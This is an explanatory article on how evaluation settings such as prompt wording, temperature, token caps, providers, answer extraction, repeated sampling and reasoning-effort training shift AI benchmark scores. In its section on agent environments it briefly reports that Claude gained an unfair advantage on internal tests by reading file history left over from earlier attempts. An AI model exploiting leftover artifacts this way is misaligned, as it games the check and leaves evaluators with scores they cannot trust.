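# How evaluation settings change an AI model's measured performance

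## What goes into a benchmark score besides the model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The score can depend on the test software as well as the model, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model alone. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of puzzle games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one set of test software and 99.9% with another.

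That software and its settings make up the evaluation harness, which gives a model the questions, runs it and scores its answers. Somebody chose each part of the harness, and following a single question through it is the easiest way to see how many choices there are.

### One question, from prompt to score

Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* includes a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The question is what GDP per person was in the United States in 1850, in 2011 prices, and the options are (A) about $300, (B) about $3,000, (C) about $8,000 and (D) about $15,000. The correct answer is B.

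The harness puts each question into a prompt template, a standard text that sets out the options and tells the model how to reply, for instance by ending with "Answer:" and a letter. The evaluator chooses the wording, and there is no agreed standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, found that popular testing libraries word the prompt differently even for a simple test. The evaluator also decides whether to put worked examples before the question, and in what order. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 MMLU questions, and its accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

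Some benchmarks also don't fix the order of the answer options. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, supplies one right answer and three wrong ones for each question, so the harness has to shuffle them. The pipeline in Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* computes the order from the question's text, so the order is the same in every run.

A system message, a standing instruction that comes before anything from the user, may precede the prompt. Epoch AI leaves it empty for every model on its benchmarking hub, whereas OpenAI's simple-evals library sends different system messages to different models. Both policies make sense, but scores produced under one are hard to compare with scores produced under the other, because evaluators often don't publish such details. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16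 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones.

Now the model starts to write. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is the setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the model gives token *i* the raw score z_i, then at temperature T the probability of drawing it is

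p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. The probabilities become 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Three of the libraries in Epoch AI's comparison have default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Evaluators who want repeatable results may choose zero, but that can lower the model's score. Lambert notes that the makers of the Qwen models warn against greedy decoding (temperature zero), and that reasoning models need a temperature above zero for their best scores.

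Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. For these models, the evaluator usually also picks a reasoning effort, such as low, medium, high or max. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to report the effort level next to the score, since higher effort generally improves performance and costs more. The setting may also fail to reach the model. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B through the reseller OpenRouter, one of OpenRouter's providers, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the effort setting correctly, and all three levels performed the same.

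The token limit caps how much the model may write, and evaluators set it partly to control cost. If the model reaches the cap before giving its answer, the harness marks the question wrong. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with caps from 8 to 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 0.08% at the lowest cap to 93.18% at the highest. A cap of 256 tokens, a more plausible setting than 8, gave 51.55%, with more than half of the answers cut off.

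Most evaluators reach the model through a provider, a company that runs it on its own computers and sends back the text. A dozen providers may offer the same open model. Some store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money, and some allow shorter outputs than they advertise. A busy provider may refuse a request, and the evaluator then has to decide whether to count that as a wrong answer or try again. Epoch AI regards the provider as the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models, and found the problem worse for newly released models, which are the ones people most want scores for.

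The model returns raw text, which for the GDP question might be two paragraphs on nineteenth-century incomes and then "Answer: B". A program then has to find the B, a step called answer extraction. Liquid AI's pipeline deletes the chain of thought and searches the rest for a letter from A to D in the expected form. A careless search rule could pick the wrong letter here, because a sentence that begins "A farm labourer in 1850" contains a standalone capital A. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same fixed set of mathematics answers and got scores of 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%. The worst rule had sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

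Some harnesses avoid extraction by not having the model write an answer. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and count the most likely letter as its answer. This works only if the letter should come next. In Verma's test of a larger Qwen model on MMLU, three sound configurations scored between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth, which checked a position where the prompt format did not reliably place the letter, scored 21.1%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

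Last, the harness compares the extracted letter with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0. The final score is the average of these values, and a single question on GPQA Diamond is worth about half a percentage point. The answer key can also be wrong. Lambert cites a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions. The official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element that chemists expect to be a reactive solid.

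### Averaging over repeated attempts

Because the software draws tokens at random, a model may answer the same question differently each time. Evaluators therefore often ask each question several times. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and Liquid AI samples each question five times. Evaluators must then decide how to score a question that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

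When a model attempts each question *k* times, its score can be mean accuracy (avg@k), which is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over all the questions, or pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The choice between them can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, on a test of ten questions with five attempts at each, suppose model X gets the same six questions right every time and never solves the other four. Its mean accuracy and its pass@5 are both 60%. Model Y has a 40% chance of success on every attempt at every question, so its mean accuracy is only 40%. But its chance of failing a question five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so its pass@5 is about 92%. X is therefore better for someone who will ask only once, while Y is better for someone who can try five times and recognise a right answer.

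Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. It is common in coding because a programmer can run tests on five candidate solutions and keep the one that works. It means much less on a four-option question, where pure guessing would give a pass@5 of about 76%.

Evaluators who want pass@k usually collect more than *k* attempts, because a small sample gives a jumpy estimate. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeeded, the standard estimate for that question is

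pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the pile are all failures. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs contain the success, so pass@2 is one half. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, which is plain mean accuracy. So when the table in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a firm that ranks models, lists a test as "pass@1" with three repeats, the figure amounts to an average over three attempts and gives no credit for the best of them.

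Lambert points out that a higher temperature can lower pass@1 but raise pass@100, presumably because each attempt is worse on average but the attempts vary more, so at least one of them is more likely to succeed. Where users need an agent to work every time, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests measuring pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each attempt has a pass^3 of about 42%.

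### When the model is an agent

The GDP question takes one prompt and one reply. An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, possibly for hours. The evaluation choices already described apply at every turn, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

The scaffold is the part of the harness that gives an agent its instructions, tools and memory. (Anthropic also calls it an agent harness, and many people use "harness" for both.) Tools are programs the agent may call, such as a web search or a command line. Memory is the information the scaffold carries over from one turn to the next, and it was the main difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 runs. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software, Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changed the score by up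 to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

An agent's score also depends on its execution environment, typically a sealed-off virtual computer holding the files for the task. This environment can have faults that a multiple-choice test cannot. It may fail to start. OpenAI once reported results on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. It may also be too slow for the time allowed. Lambert cites reruns of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, in which time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points. Faults in the environment can also raise a score. On some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the file history left over from previous attempts.

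The scoring method also varies. An agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end.

### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose a model is marked wrong on the 1850 question. It may be unable to work out the answer and choose C. It may be reasoning its way to B when the token limit cuts it off. Or it may write the right answer, "roughly three thousand dollars", without a letter, so the extraction program finds nothing to mark. The harness records a zero in all three cases, but only in the first is the model unable to do the task.

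A difference between two scores often has more than one cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. The score was 95% after these faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive scaffold. Because both the scaffold and the grading changed, we can't tell from these two scores how much of the increase came from each.

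A very low score can suggest that something besides the model's knowledge affected the result. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured a mean of 15% over 16 runs for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, although guessing would score 25%. A model that only lacked the knowledge should score near 25%, but Yi-34B-Chat was not giving its answers in the form the scorer required. Anthropic says that when today's strongest models score zero over many attempts, the most common reason is a broken task. A reference solution, which is a worked answer that passes the grader, at least proves that the task can be solved.

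In less obvious cases, the evaluator has to read what the model wrote. A reply that stops mid-sentence suggests that it hit the token limit, and a correct answer scored as zero suggests a fault in the scorer. It is harder to show that the model lacks the ability, because no single transcript can rule out that a better prompt, more tokens or another tool would have helped. Choosing the prompt, token limit and tools so that a model shows what it can do is called elicitation, and the strength of any claim that a model cannot do something depends on how well this was done.

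## How much does a score vary when nothing is changed?

Running the same model twice in the same harness with the same settings usually produces two different scores. This run-to-run variation limits how much anyone can conclude from a gain after switching to a new prompt or a higher effort level. Its size depends mainly on the number of questions and on how many attempts the score averages. On a 30-question mathematics test, a single run often lands 5 points or more from the model's own average. On all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, three identical runs of a reasoning system built on Gemini 3 Flash had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points (*PoTRE*, 2026). The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one run and the average of all the runs.

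### Why identical requests get different answers

Random sampling is the obvious cause of this variation. Each token depends on the text so far, so one different token can change everything after it. Suppose a model could begin its answer to a geometry problem with either "Let" or "Draw". After "Let" it may set up coordinates and use algebra, and after "Draw" it may look for similar triangles. If one method is more error-prone than the other, the random choice of the first word can determine whether the answer is right.

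Agents make many more choices than a model answering one question, and they act on the results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated every configuration ten times and collected 60,000 attempts. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different repair strategies. The best and worst of ten runs with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points, based on one run of each system, may therefore be due to chance.

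Results on individual tasks vary much more than the total score. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on more than a third of them it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business software, reports a more extreme case. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The paper attributes this variation to mistakes that can occur at each decision point and compound. Scores varied most on tasks that spanned several applications and least on simple tasks within a single application.

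### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repeatability

A temperature of zero removes the random draws, but the same request can still produce different text. Scores for the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had standard deviations between runs of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature zero, and 0.7 to 1.5 points at the temperatures the models' makers recommend.

Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its token probabilities from enormous numbers of such sums.

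Rounding alone would produce the same error every time, so the order of the additions must also change between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, traces this change mainly to how busy the server is. A provider processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch's size affects how the software divides long sums among the processor's cores, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. Other customers' traffic can thus alter the last digits of a calculation, even though their text never mixes with the evaluator's.

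The company sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then swapped in routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate timing test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team behind the model-serving program SGLang, gives the same explanation and describes a repeatable mode based on those routines.

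Scores can also vary with hardware and batch size. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The models ran in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the 12 set-ups. For the two models that don't write long chains of thought, it was below 2 points. The length of the reasoning models' answers also varied, with a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens.

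A tiny rounding error can change which token the model picks because the top two are often nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software picked a different word on each set-up, and the two chains of thought differed from that point on. Long reasoning contains many near-ties, which would explain why reasoning models are affected most.

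Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, saying that the operations a model normally runs don't depend on which thread finishes first. It shows that a processor repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result. Its test with 1,000 identical replies is strong evidence that batch size causes the variation, at least on a single machine. The dispute makes little difference to an evaluator, since both explanations lead to the same advice about controlling batch size and hardware.

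Calculating with more digits also reduces the variation. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, only 2.2% of the examples diverged between set-ups with 32-bit numbers, compared with over 90% in BF16. But 32-bit arithmetic doubles the memory and time a model needs. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than working in 32 bits throughout. Someone who tests a closed model through a provider can't use any of these remedies, because the provider chooses the machines, the number format and the batches.

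Evaluators sometimes instead fix the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. This can make runs agree, but only on the result of one arbitrary draw. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tried 16 seeds and asked every question 16 times under each. Repeating a question under one seed soon stopped changing the result, so the 16 attempts were closer to copies than to separate samples. Changing the seed moved scores much more than an ordinary rerun did, and with a lucky seed a small model could match a larger one.

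Setting the temperature to zero may also understate a model's performance. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, and its results were no more repeatable at zero. Devstral-2, another model in the same study, scored about the same at both temperatures.

### Three meanings of chain-of-thought stability

When people call a model's reasoning stable, they may mean that its final answers agree across runs, that its reasoning is similar across runs, or that its answer stays the same when the question is reworded. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

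Agreement of final answers is the easiest to measure. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

C = 1 − H / log m, with H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the share of runs that give answer *a* and *m* is the number of possible answers, taken as at least two. H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. On a true-or-false question, ten matching answers give C = 1, an even split gives 0, and a split of nine to one gives 0.53. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

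Other measures count only correct answers that a model gives reliably. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, reports this consistency score beside ordinary accuracy, and the gap between them averages 10.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had higher accuracy than GPT-5.4 (74.3% against 70.7%) but lower consistency (58.0% against 63.0%), so the better choice depends on whether someone asks each question once or needs the same right answer every time.

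*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how early a model settles on its answer. It cuts a chain of thought off partway, has the model finish it many times from there, and counts how many continuations reach the original answer. If eight of ten do, the stability at that point is 0.8. Correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, and models sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early.

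Similarity of reasoning is harder to measure, because two explanations can make the same argument in different words, or opposite arguments in nearly the same words. *Reference-Free Score* takes only the runs that reached the most common answer and breaks each chain of thought into separate claims. It then lines up the claims from different runs in order and uses a small language model to estimate whether each claim implies its counterpart. An unmatched claim counts as a full difference. The paper prefers this method to a comparison of general meaning, which takes less compute but can rate two contradictory claims as similar.

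A model can give the same answer on repeated runs but different reasons for it. *The Stability Trap* (2026) had models judge repeatedly whether texts followed their instructions. The judges gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but their reasons varied widely, with a similarity score of 71.9% on one simple check. This variation may not matter to someone who needs only the verdict, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to use the written reasons as evidence. Providers often hide the chain of thought, which prevents outside evaluators from making this comparison.

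Rewording a prompt changes the input, so a rewording test doesn't measure how much a score varies when nothing is changed. *PoTRE* ran its reasoning system with differently worded strategy instructions. The standard deviation of the total score across the versions was 0.29 points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.85 with Gemini 3 Flash and 2.90 with DeepSeek V3.2. A total score can stay level while a model gets some questions newly right and others newly wrong, so a small standard deviation doesn't show that the individual answers stayed the same.

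Papers sometimes confuse these measurements. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) defines consistency as giving the same output for inputs with the same meaning, which sounds like a rewording test, but it measured agreement over three rounds of the same questions.

A model can give similar results from run to run and still do badly. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gave small open models a written brief about a place and ran each set-up ten times. Gemma-3-1B was moderately stable across its runs, but only 40% of its output was true to the brief, one of the two lowest shares in the study. In the expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench*, the steadiest model was Doubao, which scored 0.10 in all three runs.

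### ReasonBENCH, and whether effort makes a model steadier

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) studied how much scores vary when the same test is rerun. It tested 12 models with plain prompts and, separately, ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure for using the model, such as asking for a chain of thought, voting among several chains or searching a tree of partial solutions. The six tasks were arithmetic puzzles, college science problems, short Python programs, questions that draw on several documents, sonnets, and a sample of Humanity's Last Exam. Each task had between 50 and 109 items, and the main experiments ran each combination of task and model or strategy up to 30 times.

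On the document questions, when one run of each was compared, the best strategy beat its closest rival 77% of the time and the best model beat its closest rival 88% of the time. The typical 95% confidence interval for a model's score narrowed from about 5 points wide after three runs to 3.2 after ten and 1.9 after 30.

The study also analyzed the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of individual item scores. About three quarters of it came from identifiable sources, mostly from some items being harder than others and some systems being better at particular tasks. Repeat effects, which are shifts that raise or lower a whole run, accounted for only 1.2% of the variance among strategies and 0.6% among models. These percentages don't include all the variation between runs. If a model gets question 12 right in one run and wrong in the next, that difference counts toward the unexplained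 remainder, which was about a quarter of the total.

Potamitis and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the variation:

- Lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce it, in a subset of strategies and tasks.
- Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average score of every strategy, in the simplest one from 0.11 to 0.31, but left the spread between runs about the same.
- Some strategies score their own partial solutions as they go. Replacing those estimates with a perfect checker, on the arithmetic puzzles, raised the average and reduced the spread.
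- Larger models varied less than their smaller siblings.

GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were each run ten times at each reasoning-effort setting on all six tasks. Higher effort used more tokens, but the spread between runs did not shrink, and the differences in average score were within the run-to-run uncertainty. This is evidence that longer reasoning does not necessarily make a model's scores more repeatable, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, so a 20% reduction in the spread on any one task could easily go unnoticed. The three models were also all small or fast, and on Humanity's Last Exam another model marked the answers, which may have added variation.

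Comparisons of models with reasoning switched on and off give mixed results on consistency. In the clinical study, reasoning lowered the agreement between rounds by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. In the study of written briefs, reasoning did not make the small models more consistent, and Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning was the second least stable configuration. Yet the most consistent model in *BrainBench* was Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, at 74.0% consistency and 80.3% accuracy. A longer chain of reasoning has more places to diverge but also gives the model more chances to correct a mistake, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the model and the task.

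### Small mathematics tests and older open models

Much of the alarm about unstable scores began with two 2025 studies of small open models on short mathematics tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models 20 times each on tests that included AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40. A single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC.

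Hochlehnert and colleagues give the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points. The top of that range is hard to believe, because if chance affects each problem independently, the standard deviation on a 30-problem test like AIME 2024 cannot be much above 9 points. In their own results table, most of the standard deviations for AIME 2024, based on ten runs, are between 3 and 8 points, so 15 points may be the difference between the best and worst runs. Even a standard deviation of 5 points can obscure many published improvements. The makers of the OpenRS models had reported large gains over their starting model, but in the rerun, one of them, Open-RS1, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, and the starting model scored 28.7%. DeepScaleR, which was built from the same starting model, scored 37.0%, and its improvement held up across the tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs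 on tests this small.

They also tested the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Hardware probably doesn't account for the whole difference. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, averages of ten runs have a standard deviation of about 2, and the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

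Sun and colleagues, who ran the seed experiment, reran four models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family with nothing changed and found differences of only 0 to 1.4 points on two AIME tests and GPQA Diamond. This is consistent with the other study because Sun and colleagues asked each question 64 times. Averaging 64 runs divides the standard deviation by 8, so a standard deviation of 6 points becomes 0.75, and two such averages should differ by about a point.

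When Sun and colleagues split a model across two processors instead of running it on one, its scores changed by less than 2 points. Yuan and colleagues found that, with random sampling and 64 attempts per AIME problem, the standard deviation of scores across hardware set-ups was below 1 point for every model. Averaging over many attempts therefore also removes most of the hardware effect.

The models in these studies are now old, and stronger ones should vary less on the same questions. On a 30-question test, if luck on each question is independent, the score's standard deviation is at most 9 points at 50% accuracy and 4 points at 95%, which is still more than one question is worth.

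### The standard error of a score

The standard error of a score estimates how far chance is likely to have moved it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have used. Chance then affects the score through both the choice of questions and random variation in the model's answer to each one.

Suppose a model has a probability x_i of answering question *i* correctly. These probabilities differ because some questions are harder than others, and the variance of x_i is the between-question variance. Even on one question, the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A single attempt has variance x_i(1 − x_i), and the average of this over all questions is the within-question variance. If there are *n* questions and the model tries each one *k* times, then

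variance of the score = (between-question variance + within-question variance / k) / n.

The standard error is the square root of this. Extra attempts shrink only the within-question term, while extra questions shrink both.

For one attempt per question, marked right or wrong, there is no need to know the two variances separately. They add up to p(1 − p), where *p* is the overall accuracy. Take a model that scores 77% on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The standard error is

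√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030,

or about 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 71% to 83%.

The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both have errors. If two scores of this kind come from separate samples of questions, the standard error of their difference is √2 × 3.0, or 4.2 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points. So two equally good models could score 73% and 81% by chance. Models that answer the same questions tend to get many of the same ones wrong, so comparing them question by question can detect smaller differences.

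How much repeated attempts help depends on how the model's 77% is spread across the questions. If the model always solves 60% of the questions, never solves 6%, and has an even chance on each of the other 34%, the within-question variance is 0.085 and the between-question variance is 0.092. The table gives the standard error in percentage points, first for questions of this kind in general and then for these 198 questions alone.

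| Attempts per question | Questions of this kind | These 198 questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 0 |

The last column treats the question set as fixed, so the between-question term drops out and the variance of the score is the within-question variance divided by *nk*. This is the right figure for someone who reruns a benchmark and wants to know whether the score changed by more than chance. In the example, two reruns could differ by chance by nearly 6 points with one attempt per question, and by about 1.4 points with 16 attempts per question, the number Epoch AI uses for most models on GPQA Diamond.

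Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the fixed-set figure is the wrong one for most claims about ability. It suits cases where only those exact questions matter, such as a published driving-theory test or a list of famous unsolved problems. Most people who read a GPQA score care about science questions in general, and for that purpose even a perfectly repeatable model has an uncertain score. If two such models get 50 and 52 right on the same 100 true-or-false questions, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order. Wang also finds that in comparisons of two models on the same questions, random variation between attempts usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions, so repeated attempts are more valuable there than the middle column suggests.

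Treating related answers as independent can make a standard error too small. Sixteen attempts at 198 questions produce 3,168 answers, and putting 3,168 into the formula for single attempts gives a standard error of 0.7 points. The table's figure for questions of this kind is 2.2, because 16 answers to one question give little information about how the model would do on a different one. Miller warns of a similar problem when questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when every question was treated as independent and 1.34 when the grouping was taken into account.

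Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the error, even where it would make the answers repeatable. On true-or-false questions where a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer reduces the error.

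## What does a reasoning-effort setting control?

A reasoning-effort setting changes how much a model writes while it works on a request and, in an agent, how many actions it takes. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The setting usually reaches the model as text. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models get a line such as "Reasoning effort: high" in the system message. Adding that line to the prompt of a model that wasn't trained to respond to it would not have the same effect.

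### How a model learns effort levels

DeepSeek describes one such training method in detail in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. A line at the start of the system message requests an effort level *b* between 1 and 100, and the model answers each task several times at each of several levels. A correct answer earns a reward, and every answer loses some reward for its length:

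deduction = min(C, k(b) × ℓ / L), with k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min) / τ).

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest deduction allowed. The penalty rate for reasoning, k(b), equals k₀ at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training, and falls as the requested effort rises. Each increase of τ in the effort level reduces the rate to about 37% of its previous value.

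Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 70% of the time with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 90% of the time with 20,000, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If the penalty at effort 50 is 0.2 points per 10,000 tokens, short reasoning averages 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 points and long reasoning averages 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so training favours short reasoning. If τ is 25, the penalty at effort 100 falls to 0.027 points per 10,000 tokens. Short reasoning then averages 0.69 points and long reasoning 0.85, so training favours long reasoning.

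DeepSeek compares each answer only with others at the same effort level, so it never judges a long answer at effort 100 against a short one at effort 50. Users can request values between the trained levels. DeepSeek's public service offers three settings, low, high and max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100, so "low" is the middle of the scale.

Other developers use variations on this idea. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with an effort value and a penalty proportional to length. Moonshot gave its Kimi K3 model a token budget for each problem instead of a penalty for each token. Raschka explains that on simple checkable tasks, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer over the budget earned −1. Moonshot trained nine specialist models this way, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of work, and then trained a single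 model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine. Nvidia first trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on examples of medium-effort reasoning written by gpt-oss-120B, then used reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has not published its method, though Raschka suspects it combines examples with length penalties. Anthropic has confirmed the general approach without giving a formula. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that Claude receives the effort level along with the prompt, and that it learned in training how to behave at each level.

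### Budgets, caps and adaptive thinking

Training of this kind makes a model tend to write more or less, but a model at low effort can still write 50,000 tokens on a problem that is hard for it. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

A thinking-token budget limits how many tokens a model can use for reasoning, not counting its answer. When Qwen3's chain of thought reaches the budget, software stops it, inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and has the model answer from its reasoning so far. Qwen3's developers did not train it specifically for this, whereas Nvidia trained Nemotron on chains of thought cut off at random points. Anthropic and Google offered budgets on earlier models but now recommend effort levels instead.

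An output cap limits everything the model writes, including hidden reasoning, and cuts the text off at the limit, even mid-sentence. OpenAI warns that a model can use the whole cap on reasoning and return no visible answer, and suggests initially leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. An evaluator who raises the effort level may also need to raise the cap to avoid cutting off more answers.

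With adaptive thinking, the model decides whether to reason before answering and for how long. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude almost always reasons first at high effort, may skip reasoning for simple queries at medium effort, and skips it for simple tasks at low effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, even at a high setting. Two questions in the same benchmark can therefore get very different amounts of reasoning at the same effort level.

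Researchers disagree about whether effort acts more like an upper limit or a multiplier. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) concluded that it works mainly as an upper limit, after finding that two models wrote almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort on arithmetic and differed only modestly on logic tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and found something closer to a multiplier. On Terminal-Bench command-line tasks that a model solved at every effort level, going from low to xhigh (a level between high and max) multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

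The kind of task may explain the difference. Once a model has solved an arithmetic problem, there is little left to do, but an agent at a command line can always inspect another file or run another test. Hallie writes that higher effort generally does not make Claude use extra tokens on simple tasks. That could be true of a single sum and still fit the Terminal-Bench results, where even the tasks solved at every effort level take several steps.

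### More actions as well as more reasoning

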